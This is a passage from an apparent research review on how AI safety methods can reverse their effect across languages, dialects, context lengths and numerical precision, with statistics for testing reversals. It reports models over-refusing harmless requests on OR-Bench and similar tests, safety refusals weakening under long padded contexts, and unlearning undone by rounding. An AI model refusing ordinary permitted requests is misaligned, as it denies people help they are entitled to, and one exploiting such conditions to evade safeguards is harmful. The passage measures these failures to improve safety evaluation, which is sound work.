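In Study 3, Fukui tested a technique from group therapy by adding a request that agents address specific people by name when protecting others or expressing concern. In Japanese, this lowered the ratio of group words to individual words from 310:1 to 43:1, so the agents referred to individuals more often. But the index rose from −0.12 to +0.43, a difference that could be due to chance. When the added request was in English, the Japanese groups scored significantly higher than groups with no instructions (*g* = +0.765, *p* = .040).

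In other Japanese runs, only two of the ten agents received the added request. Those two scored +1.74, compared with +0.14 for the other eight (*p* = .054), and Fukui concludes that the request itself caused harm. When all ten agents had the request, the index went up even though they refused an order to stay silent 63% of the time, compared with 38% under the ordinary safety instruction.

Study 3 also repeated the main comparison from Study 1. The benefit in English was larger than in Study 1 (*g* = −2.72) and the harm in Japanese was smaller (+0.53). With 15 runs per group, an effect of +0.53 could easily be due to chance.

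### One model out of three

Study 4 used two other models, with ten runs per combination. The table compares their Hedges' *g* with Llama's from Study 1.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 (*p* < .001) | +0.77 (*p* = .038) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 (*p* = .012) | −0.50 (*p* = .27) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | −0.62 (*p* = .17) | −0.14 (*p* = .75) |

The harm in Japanese appeared only in Llama 3.3 70B. Neither new model showed any sign of it, though the samples were too small to rule out moderate harm in Qwen. The benefit in English is better supported, because all three models showed a reduction and it was significant in two of them.

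The comparison between models also has problems. In both new models, the instruction failed Fukui's check, which required it to increase protective speech by at least 20%. GPT-4o-mini wrote private thoughts in only 0.8% of its Japanese utterances, compared with 5.9% for Llama and 20.5% for Qwen, so the monologue component means little for that model. All three models are well behind the current best. Fukui excluded Claude because it had helped with the analysis and writing.

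### Risk compensation and simpler explanations

Fukui compares the result to risk compensation, the idea that people take more risks when a safety device makes them feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that legally required safety devices in cars had not reduced highway deaths because drivers responded by taking more risks. In the simulations, agents would talk about protecting one another, treat the group as safe, and let the coercion continue.

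The proposed explanation for this result in Japanese is the language's conventions. About 89% of protective statements in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or suggested changing the rules. The program that classified the statements exaggerates this difference, because it counted any protective statement with a harmony word as an appeal to harmony, even if the statement also defended someone by name.

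This explanation does not fit the index. Protective speech of any kind lowers it, so more appeals to harmony would improve the Japanese groups' scores. It is also unclear whether the instruction increased protective speech in Japanese. Fukui reports an increase of 63% for Llama in the main text but 2% in a supplementary table. Risk compensation would predict more risky behaviour, but sexual content fell on average in both groups of languages in Study 2. The study did not measure whether the agents treated their situation as safer.

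A simpler possible explanation is that Llama handles an English instruction differently in a Japanese conversation. Fukui acknowledges that the study cannot rule this out. The study never tested the full safety instruction in Japanese. Translation could also matter, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the characters and events for Study 2 and no native speaker reviewed the translations.

In a companion paper, Fukui makes the broader claim that methods for making models safe inherently produce this kind of harm. The index fell in English in all three models, which is evidence against that claim.

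### Follow-up studies and clearer reversals

The closest follow-ups are by the same author. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) compares four models using the Dissociation Index. It reports a full replication of an earlier Japanese result in Llama, but it reused existing Llama data, and none of the other models showed the full pattern. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the type of instruction mattered more than the language. Rules with reasons gave average scores of +0.66 in Japanese and +0.72 in English, while an appeal to the agent's own character gave −0.88 and −0.67. This comparison was exploratory, and a higher score does not necessarily mean more harm.

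*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in English, in groups of five. The effect of a similar safety instruction on the pathology index depended on how the group was organised (*p* = .002). In groups with a hidden coordinator, the index fell from +1.94 to +1.08 with the instruction. The instruction may simply have helped some groups more than others, so the dependence on group organisation does not establish that its effect reversed.

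The same study shows how unreliable keyword scoring can be. Teams of agents reviewed a software document with three planted errors, and according to keyword scoring, all 125 teams found at least one. But the scoring also registered at least one hit in all 60 reviews of a version without the errors.

Japanese does not always make models behave worse. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that, in a simulated nuclear crisis where one side could strike without fear of retaliation, models used moral language in 80% of Japanese runs and 43% of English ones. In one example, a Claude Sonnet model launched in English but held back in Japanese. The prompt did not mention ethics, so this is evidence about language, not about safety instructions.

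Sun and colleagues give clearer evidence that a safety measure can reverse its effect. They inserted examples of earlier refusals instead of giving a safety instruction, which made Llama-3.3-70B much safer on harmful tasks and Qwen3-30B much less safe. The reversal was between models, not languages, but they measured whether an agent did or attempted something harmful, which is much closer to actual harm than a count of words and private thoughts.

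## Common causes, and why a single score conceals the reversal

The six cases differ in what reverses and in how good the evidence is. In the table, a reversal of error concerns one system, a reversal of effect compares using a method with not using it, and opposite shifts compare two systems.

| Safety method | Condition | Pattern | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Task difficulty | Reversal of error | Confidence changes less than accuracy | Strong: many models, several kinds of task and a controlled test |
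| Hate-speech detectors | Language | Reversal of error in some systems | Fixed thresholds and uneven coverage of languages | Moderate: five systems and eleven languages, but few templates |
| Image-prompt filters | English dialect | Opposite shifts, and a possible reversal of error in one filter | Reaction to wording | Moderate: thousands of matched prompts, all machine-written |
| Refusal in agents | Context length | Opposite shifts | Possibly training on short prompts | Weak: four models and only the easiest tasks |
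| Unlearning | Numerical precision | Reversal of error | Edits too small to survive rounding | Moderate: several studies agree on simple 4-bit rounding, but results for other formats conflict |
| Safety instructions in groups of agents | Language | Reversal of effect | Unknown | Weak: one model of three, scored by counting words |

The evidence is strongest where researchers changed one condition and measured both errors, as LifeEval did for confidence and the tests with news articles did for unlearning. The experiment on context length also changed one condition at a time, but it counted refusals only on harmful tasks.

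### Four kinds of cause

Stated confidence and the toxicity classifier go wrong because a setting stays fixed while the cases change. For stated confidence, that setting is the model's usual level of confidence, and for the classifier it is the 0.5 threshold.

Filters also react to wording that often accompanies harm. The four models that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2020 flagged most of the reclaimed slurs but almost none of the harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues think this is because training data often includes harmless swearing but seldom includes slurs used in solidarity, though they did not test this explanation.

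Dialect can shift a filter's scores in the same way, sometimes by different amounts for toxic and harmless text. In tests by Kim and colleagues, African American English raised NSFW-T's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.14 for harmless prompts and 0.13 for toxic ones, much like lowering the threshold. Chicano English raised the average by 0.23 for harmless prompts but only 0.05 for toxic ones, which also narrowed the gap between the two averages.

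Refusal probably becomes unstable because training covers a narrow range of conditions. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that developers train mostly on short sequences, so a task with 100,000 tokens of padding is unlike anything in the model's training. This could explain why behaviour changes when the context is very long, but not why GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok 4 Fast less. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that the two models had different safety training, which outsiders cannot inspect.

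Unlearning can fail because its edits are too small to survive rounding, or because they are so broad that the model avoids a fact the user has just supplied. One method can have both weaknesses, and fixing one does not fix the other.

The cause of the reversal is unknown for safety instructions in groups of agents. It might be narrow training, if Llama follows English instructions less well in a Japanese conversation.

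Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and under-protection both occur because systems judge a message by its form rather than by what it does. This account fits the word list and many of the dialect results, but not unlearning or stated confidence. Even systems that share this cause may need different remedies.

### Where a new threshold helps

Changing a threshold or recalibrating stated confidence works if the system still ranks cases well. NSFW-T does so in African American English, and language models often do so on a new task.

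Changing the threshold cannot help when scores no longer separate the cases they should distinguish, so a new threshold would not fix the toxicity classifier in any language, PolyGuard in Arabic, or Claude's confidence on toys.

A better model may restore separation in some conditions but not others. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model improved on the smaller one in nine languages but hardly at all in Arabic and romanised Hindi. The gap between the highest and lowest AUC across languages therefore grew from 0.20 to 0.29.

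Refusal training and unlearning have no threshold that an operator can adjust. A system prompt can make a model more or less likely to refuse, but its effect varies between models. If compression undoes the unlearning, the developer has to edit the model again.

Separate settings also require the operator to know which condition applies. A developer knows a model's numerical precision before release, and software can count tokens and usually identify a language. Dialect is harder to identify, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold to someone's prompt. The difficulty of a question is even harder to determine, and an operator who knew how hard each question was for the model would have little need for its stated confidence.

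### Scores without a sign

Scores built from absolute values, such as the expected calibration error (ECE), hide the direction of an error. LatentGuard caught 4.4 percentage points more of the toxic prompts in Jamaican English than in Standard American English, while OpenAI's filter caught 4.6 points fewer. A table of absolute differences would make the two results look almost identical.

Kim and colleagues use absolute differences to summarise their retrained filters. For filters trained only on Standard American English, the false-positive rate changed by an average of 11.5 points across the five dialects. The same calculation for NSFW-T gives 11.7 points, although its rate rose by 28.2 points in Chicano English and fell by 7.5 in Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues write that the retrained filters mostly over-flagged, but the average does not show this. Worst-group accuracy does not show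 the direction either, unless the researchers name the worst group.

### Averages over conditions

Averaging hides the reversal in the invented filter described at the start. The filter blocked 50% of harmless cases and missed 2.3% of harmful ones when every score was raised, and the two figures swapped when every score was lowered. If each setting supplies half of the harmless cases and half of the harmful ones, both error rates are 26.1% overall and the filter looks balanced.

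Averaging can also lead developers to the wrong fix. In each setting the filter's *d′* is 2, but the signal detection formula gives only 1.3 for the averaged rates. A developer who saw only the averages might conclude that the filter had lost separation and retrain it, when using a different threshold in each setting would be enough.

The larger Qwen3Guard model was mainly too strict in eight of the eleven languages and mainly too lax in two. Averaged over all eleven, it flagged 27.0% of harmless cases and missed 23.9% of implicit hate, which looks close to balanced. In English, one of the eight, it flagged 26.2% and missed 8.6%. The two languages where it was too lax were Arabic, where it flagged 28.7% and missed 63.4%, and romanised Hindi, where it flagged 19.9% and missed 77.1%. The two rates were about equal only in Mandarin.

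The averages also hide that the small model missed less hate than the larger one in Arabic (49.7%) and in romanised Hindi (72.1%). On average the small model did worse, flagging 42.7% of harmless cases and missing 33.0% of implicit hate. A platform that chose the larger model because of its averages would let through more of the hate written in those two languages.

Averages can hide differences between topics as well as languages. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) compares ways to predict whether a chatbot's response is unsafe. One adjusts the prediction to the topic, and another to features of the model's reasoning. The two methods had Brier scores (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) of 0.107 and 0.108, but their calibration errors on the worst topic were 0.068 and 0.177.

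### Counting only one kind of error

Many safety tests report only the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that produce a harmful response, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) measured both errors in 32 models released in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound suspicious, such as a question about legitimate ways to keep one's assets from being discovered. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless, and this process produced 80,000 prompts. For a harder test, Cui and colleagues selected about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused and added 600 toxic prompts.

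The models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Ranking models by how many toxic prompts they refused was therefore close to ranking them by how readily they refused in general. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because they chose the hard prompts for having provoked refusals.

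Instructions to be safe had a similar effect. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5-turbo refused about 35% more of the toxic prompts and about 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the toxic prompts and only about 10% more of the harmless ones. A test that used only toxic prompts would have shown GPT-3.5-turbo improving more than Mistral Large.

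The link between the two errors is not a law, since *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found practically none among its 21 models.

### Does reasoning make models safer?

The choice of score affects whether models appear safer when they reason before answering. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, ranked 32 open models by attack success rate and found reasoning models in the top three places. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous submission to the Conference on Language Modeling, reaches a different conclusion by also counting over-refusal.

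The submission covers 18 models. In each of three runs, every model received 100 harmful requests from the standard set HarmBench and 100 harmless ones from OR-Bench. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal. The score is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused, which medical researchers call Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate. The table shows seven of the 17 models in the main ranking.

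| Model | Harmful requests refused | Rank | Harmless requests refused | Youden's *J* | Rank by *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97% | 1 | 17% | 0.80 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 96% | 3 | 49% | 0.47 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 5 | 39% | 0.52 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 90% | 7 | 7% | 0.83 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 89% | 8 | 46% | 0.43 | 17 |
| QwQ 32B | 78% | 11 | 4% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 62% | 15 | 9% | 0.54 | 13 |

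OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, drops from third place to sixteenth, and GPT-4.1 Mini rises from seventh to first. A company that looked only at harmful requests would choose o4-mini, which wrongly refused about half of the harmless ones.

The two safety rankings are nearly unrelated across all 17 models, with a correlation of about 0.14, so the submission overstates the result by calling it a reversal. The study also compares five reasoning models with related models that answer directly, and reports that three of these pairs change places. Its figures show this for only one pair, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. In the Qwen3 and Gemini pairs, the model without reasoning was already ahead on harmful requests, by 95% to 89% and 97% to 91%.

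These tests support the main finding that reasoning does not consistently improve safety. Only DeepSeek R1 clearly scored higher than its partner without reasoning, at 0.71 compared with 0.54. In the best-controlled pair, two versions of Qwen3 235B that share a base model, the version with reasoning refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about safety decisions and adds that many existing defences mainly make models refuse more.

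The anonymous study also examined 2,844 records of the models' reasoning. When a model weighed whether to comply, it made the right decision on 81% of harmful requests and 81% of harmless ones. When it treated the decision as obvious, it was right on 61% of harmful requests and 97% of harmless ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, overall accuracy would be 81% for the first kind of reasoning and 79% for the second, which would hide that almost all of the second kind's errors are compliance with harmful requests.

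In the study, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini both got a perfect score on a set of 25 real user requests that a moderation filter had wrongly flagged and 25 harmful requests. The large difference between them in the study's rankings may therefore appear mainly on prompts designed to provoke refusals, although 50 requests are too few to rule out a moderate difference in ordinary use.

The other check counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. By that count, GPT-5 Mini refused 96% of harmful requests and 78% of harmless ones in the first run, so it was mainly too strict. By the language-model judge's count, it refused 60% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones over the three runs, so it was mainly too lax. At least one of the two methods must be badly wrong about this model. GPT-4.1 Mini scored well above o4-mini by both methods.

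Youden's *J* counts both kinds of error but doesn't show which one is more common. Mistral Small missed 38% of harmful requests and refused 9% of harmless ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% and refused 39%. Their *J* scores are nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.52. The signal detection formulas give both models a *d′* of about 1.6, with a criterion of about +0.5 for Mistral Small and −0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones about equally well but err in opposite directions. The two settings of the invented filter also have the same *J*, 0.48.

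Changing the weights changes the ranking but does not show in which direction a model errs. If letting a harmful request through counts nine times as much as refusing a harmless one, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini both score 0.81. The correlation between this ranking and the equal-weight ranking is only 0.22.

### Testing one condition

A developer who tests a safety method in only one condition can make it perform worse in the other. Suppose the developer of the invented filter tests it only in the setting with raised scores. The filter blocks half of the harmless cases, so the developer moves the threshold from 1 to 2. Both error rates in that setting return to 15.9%, but in the setting with lowered scores, the filter now misses 84% of harmful cases, up from 50%.

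Comparisons between models can be just as misleading. Grok 4 Fast looks far more cautious than GPT-4.1-nano on harmful tasks without padding, but with 200,000 tokens of padding it refused no more often than GPT-4.1-nano did.

A safety method is most likely to look perfect under the simplest condition. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a small reasoning model, each with additional safety training. Both scored 100% when they only had to retrieve a harmful request from a long text, but did less well when they had to piece the request together from fragments. On a separate set of harmless prompts, the original model refused 1.6%, while the two versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. A developer who ran only the retrieval test would have missed both problems.

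### Letting the traffic mix decide

An average over real traffic weights each condition by its share of that traffic. If 90% of both the harmful and the harmless cases for the invented filter come from the setting with raised scores, the overall false-positive rate is about 45% and the miss rate about 7%. If 90% come from the setting with lowered scores instead, the two figures swap.

A platform that grew quickly in a new country could see this change. Its dashboard would show wrongful blocks falling from 45% to 7% and misses rising from 7% to 45%, even though the filter treated each group of users as before.

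Harmful and harmless traffic can also be split differently between settings, which changes the filter's overall error rates even when its error rates within each setting stay the same. If 90% of harmless cases come from the setting with lowered scores and 90% of harmful ones from the setting with raised scores, both overall error rates are about 7%, and the filter looks excellent. If those shares are reversed, both rates are about 45%, and it looks almost useless.

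Overall accuracy also depends on the proportion of harmful to harmless cases. In a test with equal numbers of each, the invented filter is right 73.9% of the time in both settings. If only 1% of cases are harmful, its accuracy is 50.5% with raised scores and 97.2% with lowered ones, even though it misses half of all harmful cases when scores are lowered. A filter that never blocked anything would have an accuracy of 99% on the same mix of cases.

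### What single scores can still do

Single scores remain popular for good reasons. A buyer comparing 20 moderation systems in 11 languages, with two error rates per language, would otherwise have to choose one using 440 numbers. Fixing the scoring method in advance gives all suppliers the same target and makes it harder to justify a favourite afterwards. Someone who knows how much harm each type of error does can also combine the two rates into a single measure of expected harm.

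An overall score is also less noisy than the figures it combines. If the true false-positive rate is 10% and a language has 100 harmless test cases, the measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Pooling ten such languages reduces the standard error to about 1 point. Small differences between languages may therefore be due to chance even when the overall rate is fairly certain.

A single score that measures one kind of error can also rank models consistently across tests. When Cui and colleagues ranked models by how many toxic prompts they refused, the order almost exactly matched the order on AdvBench, an older set of harmful prompts (a correlation of 0.991).

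A single score can be used to detect sudden changes in a system over time if the test cases and their proportions stay the same. Such a change shows that the system or the scoring method has changed, but not whether the system has improved. On the hard prompts in *OR-Bench*, GPT-3.5-turbo's over-refusal rate fell from 57.4% in the March 2023 release to 12.7% in the January 2024 release. However, the later release also refused only 62% of toxic prompts, a smaller share than earlier releases had refused.

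A single score is safest for choosing between two systems when one of them makes fewer errors of both kinds in every condition that matters. Any weighted average of the error rates will then favour that system, provided that both face the same mix of cases. The larger Qwen3Guard model makes fewer errors of both kinds than the small one in nine of the eleven languages, so a platform that operated only in those nine could rely on an average. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, the larger model flags fewer harmless messages but misses more hateful ones, so an average could mislead a platform whose users write in either.

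## How to test whether a reversal is real

An apparent reversal can come from chance or from the tool that counts the errors. A tester can guard against both by planning the comparison before running it. The steps below draw on a protocol that Sabadin and colleagues propose for comparing languages, and on problems in the six cases.

1. Name both errors. Write down what counts as too strict and too lax, and how large a change would matter. For an unlearned model, the strict error includes failing to use a fact that the user supplies.
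2. Choose conditions from actual use. Logs show which languages, input lengths and tools are common, and the release plan gives the numerical precision. Add rare conditions if errors there would do serious harm.
3. Build matched pairs. Within each condition, pair every harmful case with a harmless one that looks as similar as possible. For example, the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" could come from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. Across conditions, pair each case with a version that differs only in the condition.
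4. Vary one condition at a time, and add a control for side effects of the change, like the typos in the dialect study. Fukui changed the language of the conversation but kept the safety instruction in English, so only the groups in other languages had to work with two languages at once.
5. Measure both errors at the threshold the product will use, and measure separation too.
6. Run the same cases without the safety method. Suppose that, with a filter, a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of test requests in English and 20% in another language. If the figures without the filter are 18% and 35%, the filter helps in both languages. If they are 18% and 15%, its effect reverses.
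7. Repeat on fresh cases. The most striking of many results probably owes something to luck, so write new cases for that condition, state the expected direction in advance, and run the test again.

Matched pairs are hard to build across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety bodies tested two models in ten languages. The Cantonese reviewers judged responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violations did not test for them in Cantonese.

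Native speakers can write cases that reflect how people use a language, but those cases differ in content as well as language. A tester can use translated pairs to isolate the effect of language, then native-written cases to check that the result holds for ordinary writing.

### Different sizes and opposite signs

Let *D* be the rate of harm with a safety method minus the rate without it, so a negative *D* means the method helps. *D* will almost always differ somewhat between conditions. Medical statisticians call a difference in size a quantitative interaction, and a difference in sign a qualitative or crossover interaction.

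Whether a method's effects differ in size can depend on the scale used to measure them. A method that halves the rate of harm might reduce it from 40% to 20% in one language and from 4% to 2% in another. The effect is ten times as large in the first language when measured in percentage points, but the same in both when measured as a ratio. The sign of an effect does not depend on which of these scales is used, because a method that raises the rate of harm raises it on both.

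The ordinary test for interaction checks only whether the effects are equal. Suppose a method changes harm by −8 points in one setting (with a standard error of 2) and by +2 points in another (standard error 2.5). The effects differ by 10 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so the test gives *p* = .002. But +2 is less than one standard error from zero, so the method might have no effect in the second setting, or even reduce harm slightly.

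Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, give an example from a trial that cooled patients during brain surgery. With cooling, good outcomes rose from 57% to 69% among men and fell from 66% to 64% among women. The difference between these effects was significant on the ordinary test (*p* = .03), but the reversal was not significant on a test for opposite signs (*p* > .2).

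Bayman and colleagues also calculated that the data raised the probability that cooling helped one sex and harmed the other from 16% to 64%. However, the probability that it did both substantially (by about 10 points) was practically zero. A tester who has decided in advance how large a reversal must be to matter can likewise distinguish between the probability of any reversal and the probability of one that large.

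### The Gail–Simon test

The statisticians Gail and Simon published the standard test for opposite signs in 1985. It needs an estimated effect *Dᵢ* and a standard error *sᵢ* for each of *q* conditions, and works as follows:

*Q*₊ = Σ (*Dᵢ*/*sᵢ*)² over the conditions where *Dᵢ* is positive

*Q*₋ = Σ (*Dᵢ*/*sᵢ*)² over the conditions where *Dᵢ* is negative

*Q* = the smaller of *Q*₊ and *Q*₋.

A large *Q* requires strong evidence in both directions. If all the estimates have the same sign, *Q* is zero. The null hypothesis is that no two true effects have opposite signs. The manual for the statistics package SAS, *The FREQ Procedure*, gives the *p*-value as

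*p* = Σ *B*(*h*) · [1 − *F*ₕ(*Q*)], summed over *h* from 1 to *q* − 1.

Here *F*ₕ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with *h* degrees of freedom, and *B*(*h*) is the probability of *h* heads in *q* − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose a method changes harm by −8 points in one setting (standard error 2) and by +5 in another (standard error 2.5). The ratios of effect to standard error are −4 and 2. Their squares are 16 and 4, and *Q* is the smaller of these, 4. With two conditions, the *p*-value is half the chi-square tail probability with one degree of freedom, or .023. The reversal is statistically significant at the 5% level because *Q* exceeds the critical value of 2.71.

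The threshold of 2.71 is 1.645 squared, so each effect only has to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. A stricter threshold is unnecessary because false alarms are most likely when one effect is large and the other is exactly zero. A false alarm then depends only on the estimate of the zero effect, which passes the threshold in the opposite direction from the large effect 5% of the time.

The original test assumes that the estimates are independent, which may not be true if the tester uses versions of the same cases in both conditions. According to *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (2024), the same threshold works for two conditions if the estimates are positively correlated, as they usually are when the cases are matched this way.

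The threshold rises with the number of conditions because several small chance effects in the same direction can add up. The table's last column shows how much a method would have to increase harm in a single condition to reach the threshold, if the standard error there is 2.5 points and the method clearly helps in all the other conditions.

| Conditions | 5% bar for *Q* | Increase needed in one condition |
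|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.71 | 4.1 points |
| 3 | 4.23 | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 5.43 | 5.8 points |
| 5 | 6.50 | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 11.0 | 8.3 points |

If the tester in the example adds a third setting where the method helps, *Q* is still 4 but *p* rises to .057. Leaving out that setting after seeing the results would be cheating, so the tester should choose a few important conditions beforehand.

The choice of outcome can also change the test's result. In one of Gail and Simon's examples, a cancer trial with four groups of patients, the effect in one group was in the opposite direction from the other three. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports *p* = .0877 for the share of patients who were free of disease after three years. For the relative rate of relapse or death, the published estimates give *p* of about .03.

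### A missed reversal is not a disproof

The Gail–Simon test often misses real reversals. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, consider a trial in ten hospitals that is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. If the treatment harms patients in two of the hospitals by as much as it helps on average, the test has at most a 35% chance of finding the reversal.

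In one simulation with five groups, ordinary tests detected the average benefit in 94% of runs and a difference between groups in 77%. The Gail–Simon test detected the reversal in 4% of runs. The range test, which uses only the most extreme result in each direction, detected it in 8%.

The most direct remedy is to test more cases in the suspect condition. Suppose a method raises harm there from 10% to 15% and clearly reduces it in one other condition. The tester needs about 540 cases with the method and 540 without it for an 80% chance of meeting the threshold for a real reversal. Running the same cases with and without the method usually reduces the number needed.

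### The test applied to two earlier cases

In Fukui's first study, giving the safety instruction to all ten agents lowered the index of harmful group behaviour by 2.49 in English and raised it by 1.52 in Japanese. The published standard deviations, with 15 runs per group, give standard errors of 0.48 and 0.70. Dividing each change by its standard error and squaring the result gives about 27 for English and 4.7 for Japanese. The smaller value exceeds the threshold of 2.71, with *p* = .015. Allowing for the small samples raises *p* to about .02.

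Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the opposite signs, if the published figures are right. But the study was exploratory, and the smaller Japanese effect in Fukui's repeat (Hedges' *g* of +0.53) gives a squared ratio of about 2.2, which is below the threshold. The two results are compatible with a moderate real effect in this model, so the repeat doesn't settle whether the reversal is real. The other two models had the same sign in both languages, so their *Q* is zero. The test also can't show whether the index measures harm.

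The test can also check whether errors reverse direction if *D* is defined as the miss rate minus the false-positive rate. For the small guard model in the eleven-language study, *D* is −26 points in English and +49 in romanised Hindi. The cases are repetitive, so a tester might double the standard errors as a rough allowance. The squared ratios of *D* to its standard error are then about 15 and 33. Both exceed the threshold of about 11.8 for eleven languages, so this model does err in opposite directions on these test cases.

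The toxicity classifier does not pass the test. It clearly flagged too much in Portuguese, but in French, Polish and Arabic its miss rate was only slightly higher than its false-positive rate. With the same allowance, the squared ratios for those three languages add up to only about 3, so the classifier's errors may not reverse.

### Why some group always comes last

Many evaluations report the gap between the groups a system serves best and worst. Sampling error produces such a gap even when the system performs equally well for every group. Suppose there are ten groups of 100 cases, all with a true error rate of 10%, so that each measured rate has a standard error of 3 points. On average, the highest measured rate will be about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate and the lowest about 1.5 below it, a gap of about 9.2 points. The table shows Sabadin and colleagues' simulated gaps, in percentage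 points, for systems with a true error rate of 10% in every group.

| Groups compared | 100 cases per group | 200 cases | 400 cases | 800 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

A permutation test shows whether an observed gap is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools the results from all groups, shuffles them into groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of shuffles, the average gap is what equal treatment would produce, and the *p*-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. If many cases come from the same template, the tester has to shuffle whole templates.

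For the larger Qwen3Guard model, false-positive rates differed between languages by 11.2 points, and a gap of 11.6 points would be expected even if the model treated the languages equally. Miss rates differed by 68.6 points, compared with an expected 23.5. The model therefore missed more hate in some languages than in others, but there is no sign that it flagged harmless cases at different rates.

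The usual bootstrap does not work for the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. It draws new samples from each group's results, calculates the gap each time, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as a confidence interval. The gap can never be negative, so when the true gap was zero in the simulations, the interval never included zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval contained it in only 64% to 76% of trials. Noise in the original results already widens the gap, and resampling adds more noise.

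If the usual error rate is 10%, testing about 200 cases per group gives an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per group. The number needed per group hardly depends on whether the tester compares five groups or twenty, but each type of error needs its own set of cases. Testing eleven languages for both types of error would therefore take 4,400 cases to detect 10-point differences and 17,600 to detect 5-point differences.

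Test cases built from the same template provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. In the eleven-language study, implicit hate had so few templates that gaps due to chance were about 1.7 times as large as they would be with independent cases. The roughly 140 cases per language therefore provide only about as much evidence as 50 independent ones. Writing more templates would help more than putting more group names into the existing ones.

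Even a real difference in one error rate between conditions does not establish a reversal. A filter that misses 5% of harmful cases in one language and 30% in another may be too lax in both.

### When the measuring tool decides the direction

Ravikumar's recommender study depended on checking whether each recommended item was in the catalog, which was difficult because models often give titles that differ slightly from the catalog's, such as *Se7en* for *Seven*. Ravikumar tested six title-matching methods against a person's judgments of 201 items.

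F1, the usual score for such tools, combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of true matches the tool finds. Ravikumar also calculated net bias, the share of items the tool finds in the catalog minus the share the person finds there.

| Matching method | F1 | Net bias, films | Net bias, businesses | Net bias, toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every title as a match | 0.782 | +0.070 | +0.350 | +0.526 |
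| Exact match | 0.656 | −0.349 | −0.188 | −0.423 |
| Token-set rule | 0.857 | +0.070 | +0.050 | +0.282 |
| Token-sort rule | 0.755 | −0.070 | −0.175 | −0.372 |
| Surface-form rules | 0.785 | −0.047 | −0.163 | −0.372 |
| Language-model judge | 0.904 | −0.023 | −0.075 | −0.013 |

Counting every title as a match scored almost the same F1 as the surface-form rules, but on toys it greatly overstated the share of real items, while the surface-form rules greatly understated it. The methods with the highest and lowest bias on toys were both simple, but the two token rules, both common ways of matching similar text, also had large biases in opposite directions.

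The token-set rule treats a short catalog entry as a match for any longer title that contains all its words. Across the whole toy catalog, it found 93.8% of the checked items, while the person found 48.9%. Because no model's average stated confidence was above 86%, this rule would probably have made the models look underconfident on toys as well as films, and the reversal, which is the main result, would have disappeared.

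Ravikumar chose the language-model judge for its low bias. It got 21.8% of the toy items wrong, compared with 2.3% of the film items, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. It is therefore more reliable for estimating the overall share of invented toys than for classifying any single toy.

Checking the tool requires evidence from another source. In an earlier round, Ravikumar showed the person doing the labeling only candidate entries chosen by the matcher under test. The labels therefore left out any true match the matcher had missed, and the matcher appeared to find 100% of true matches. Ravikumar discarded those labels.

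### Which errors can create a false reversal

If a tool's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Let *a* be the share of true cases that the tool detects, and *b* the share of other cases that it counts by mistake. Then

measured rate = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × true rate.

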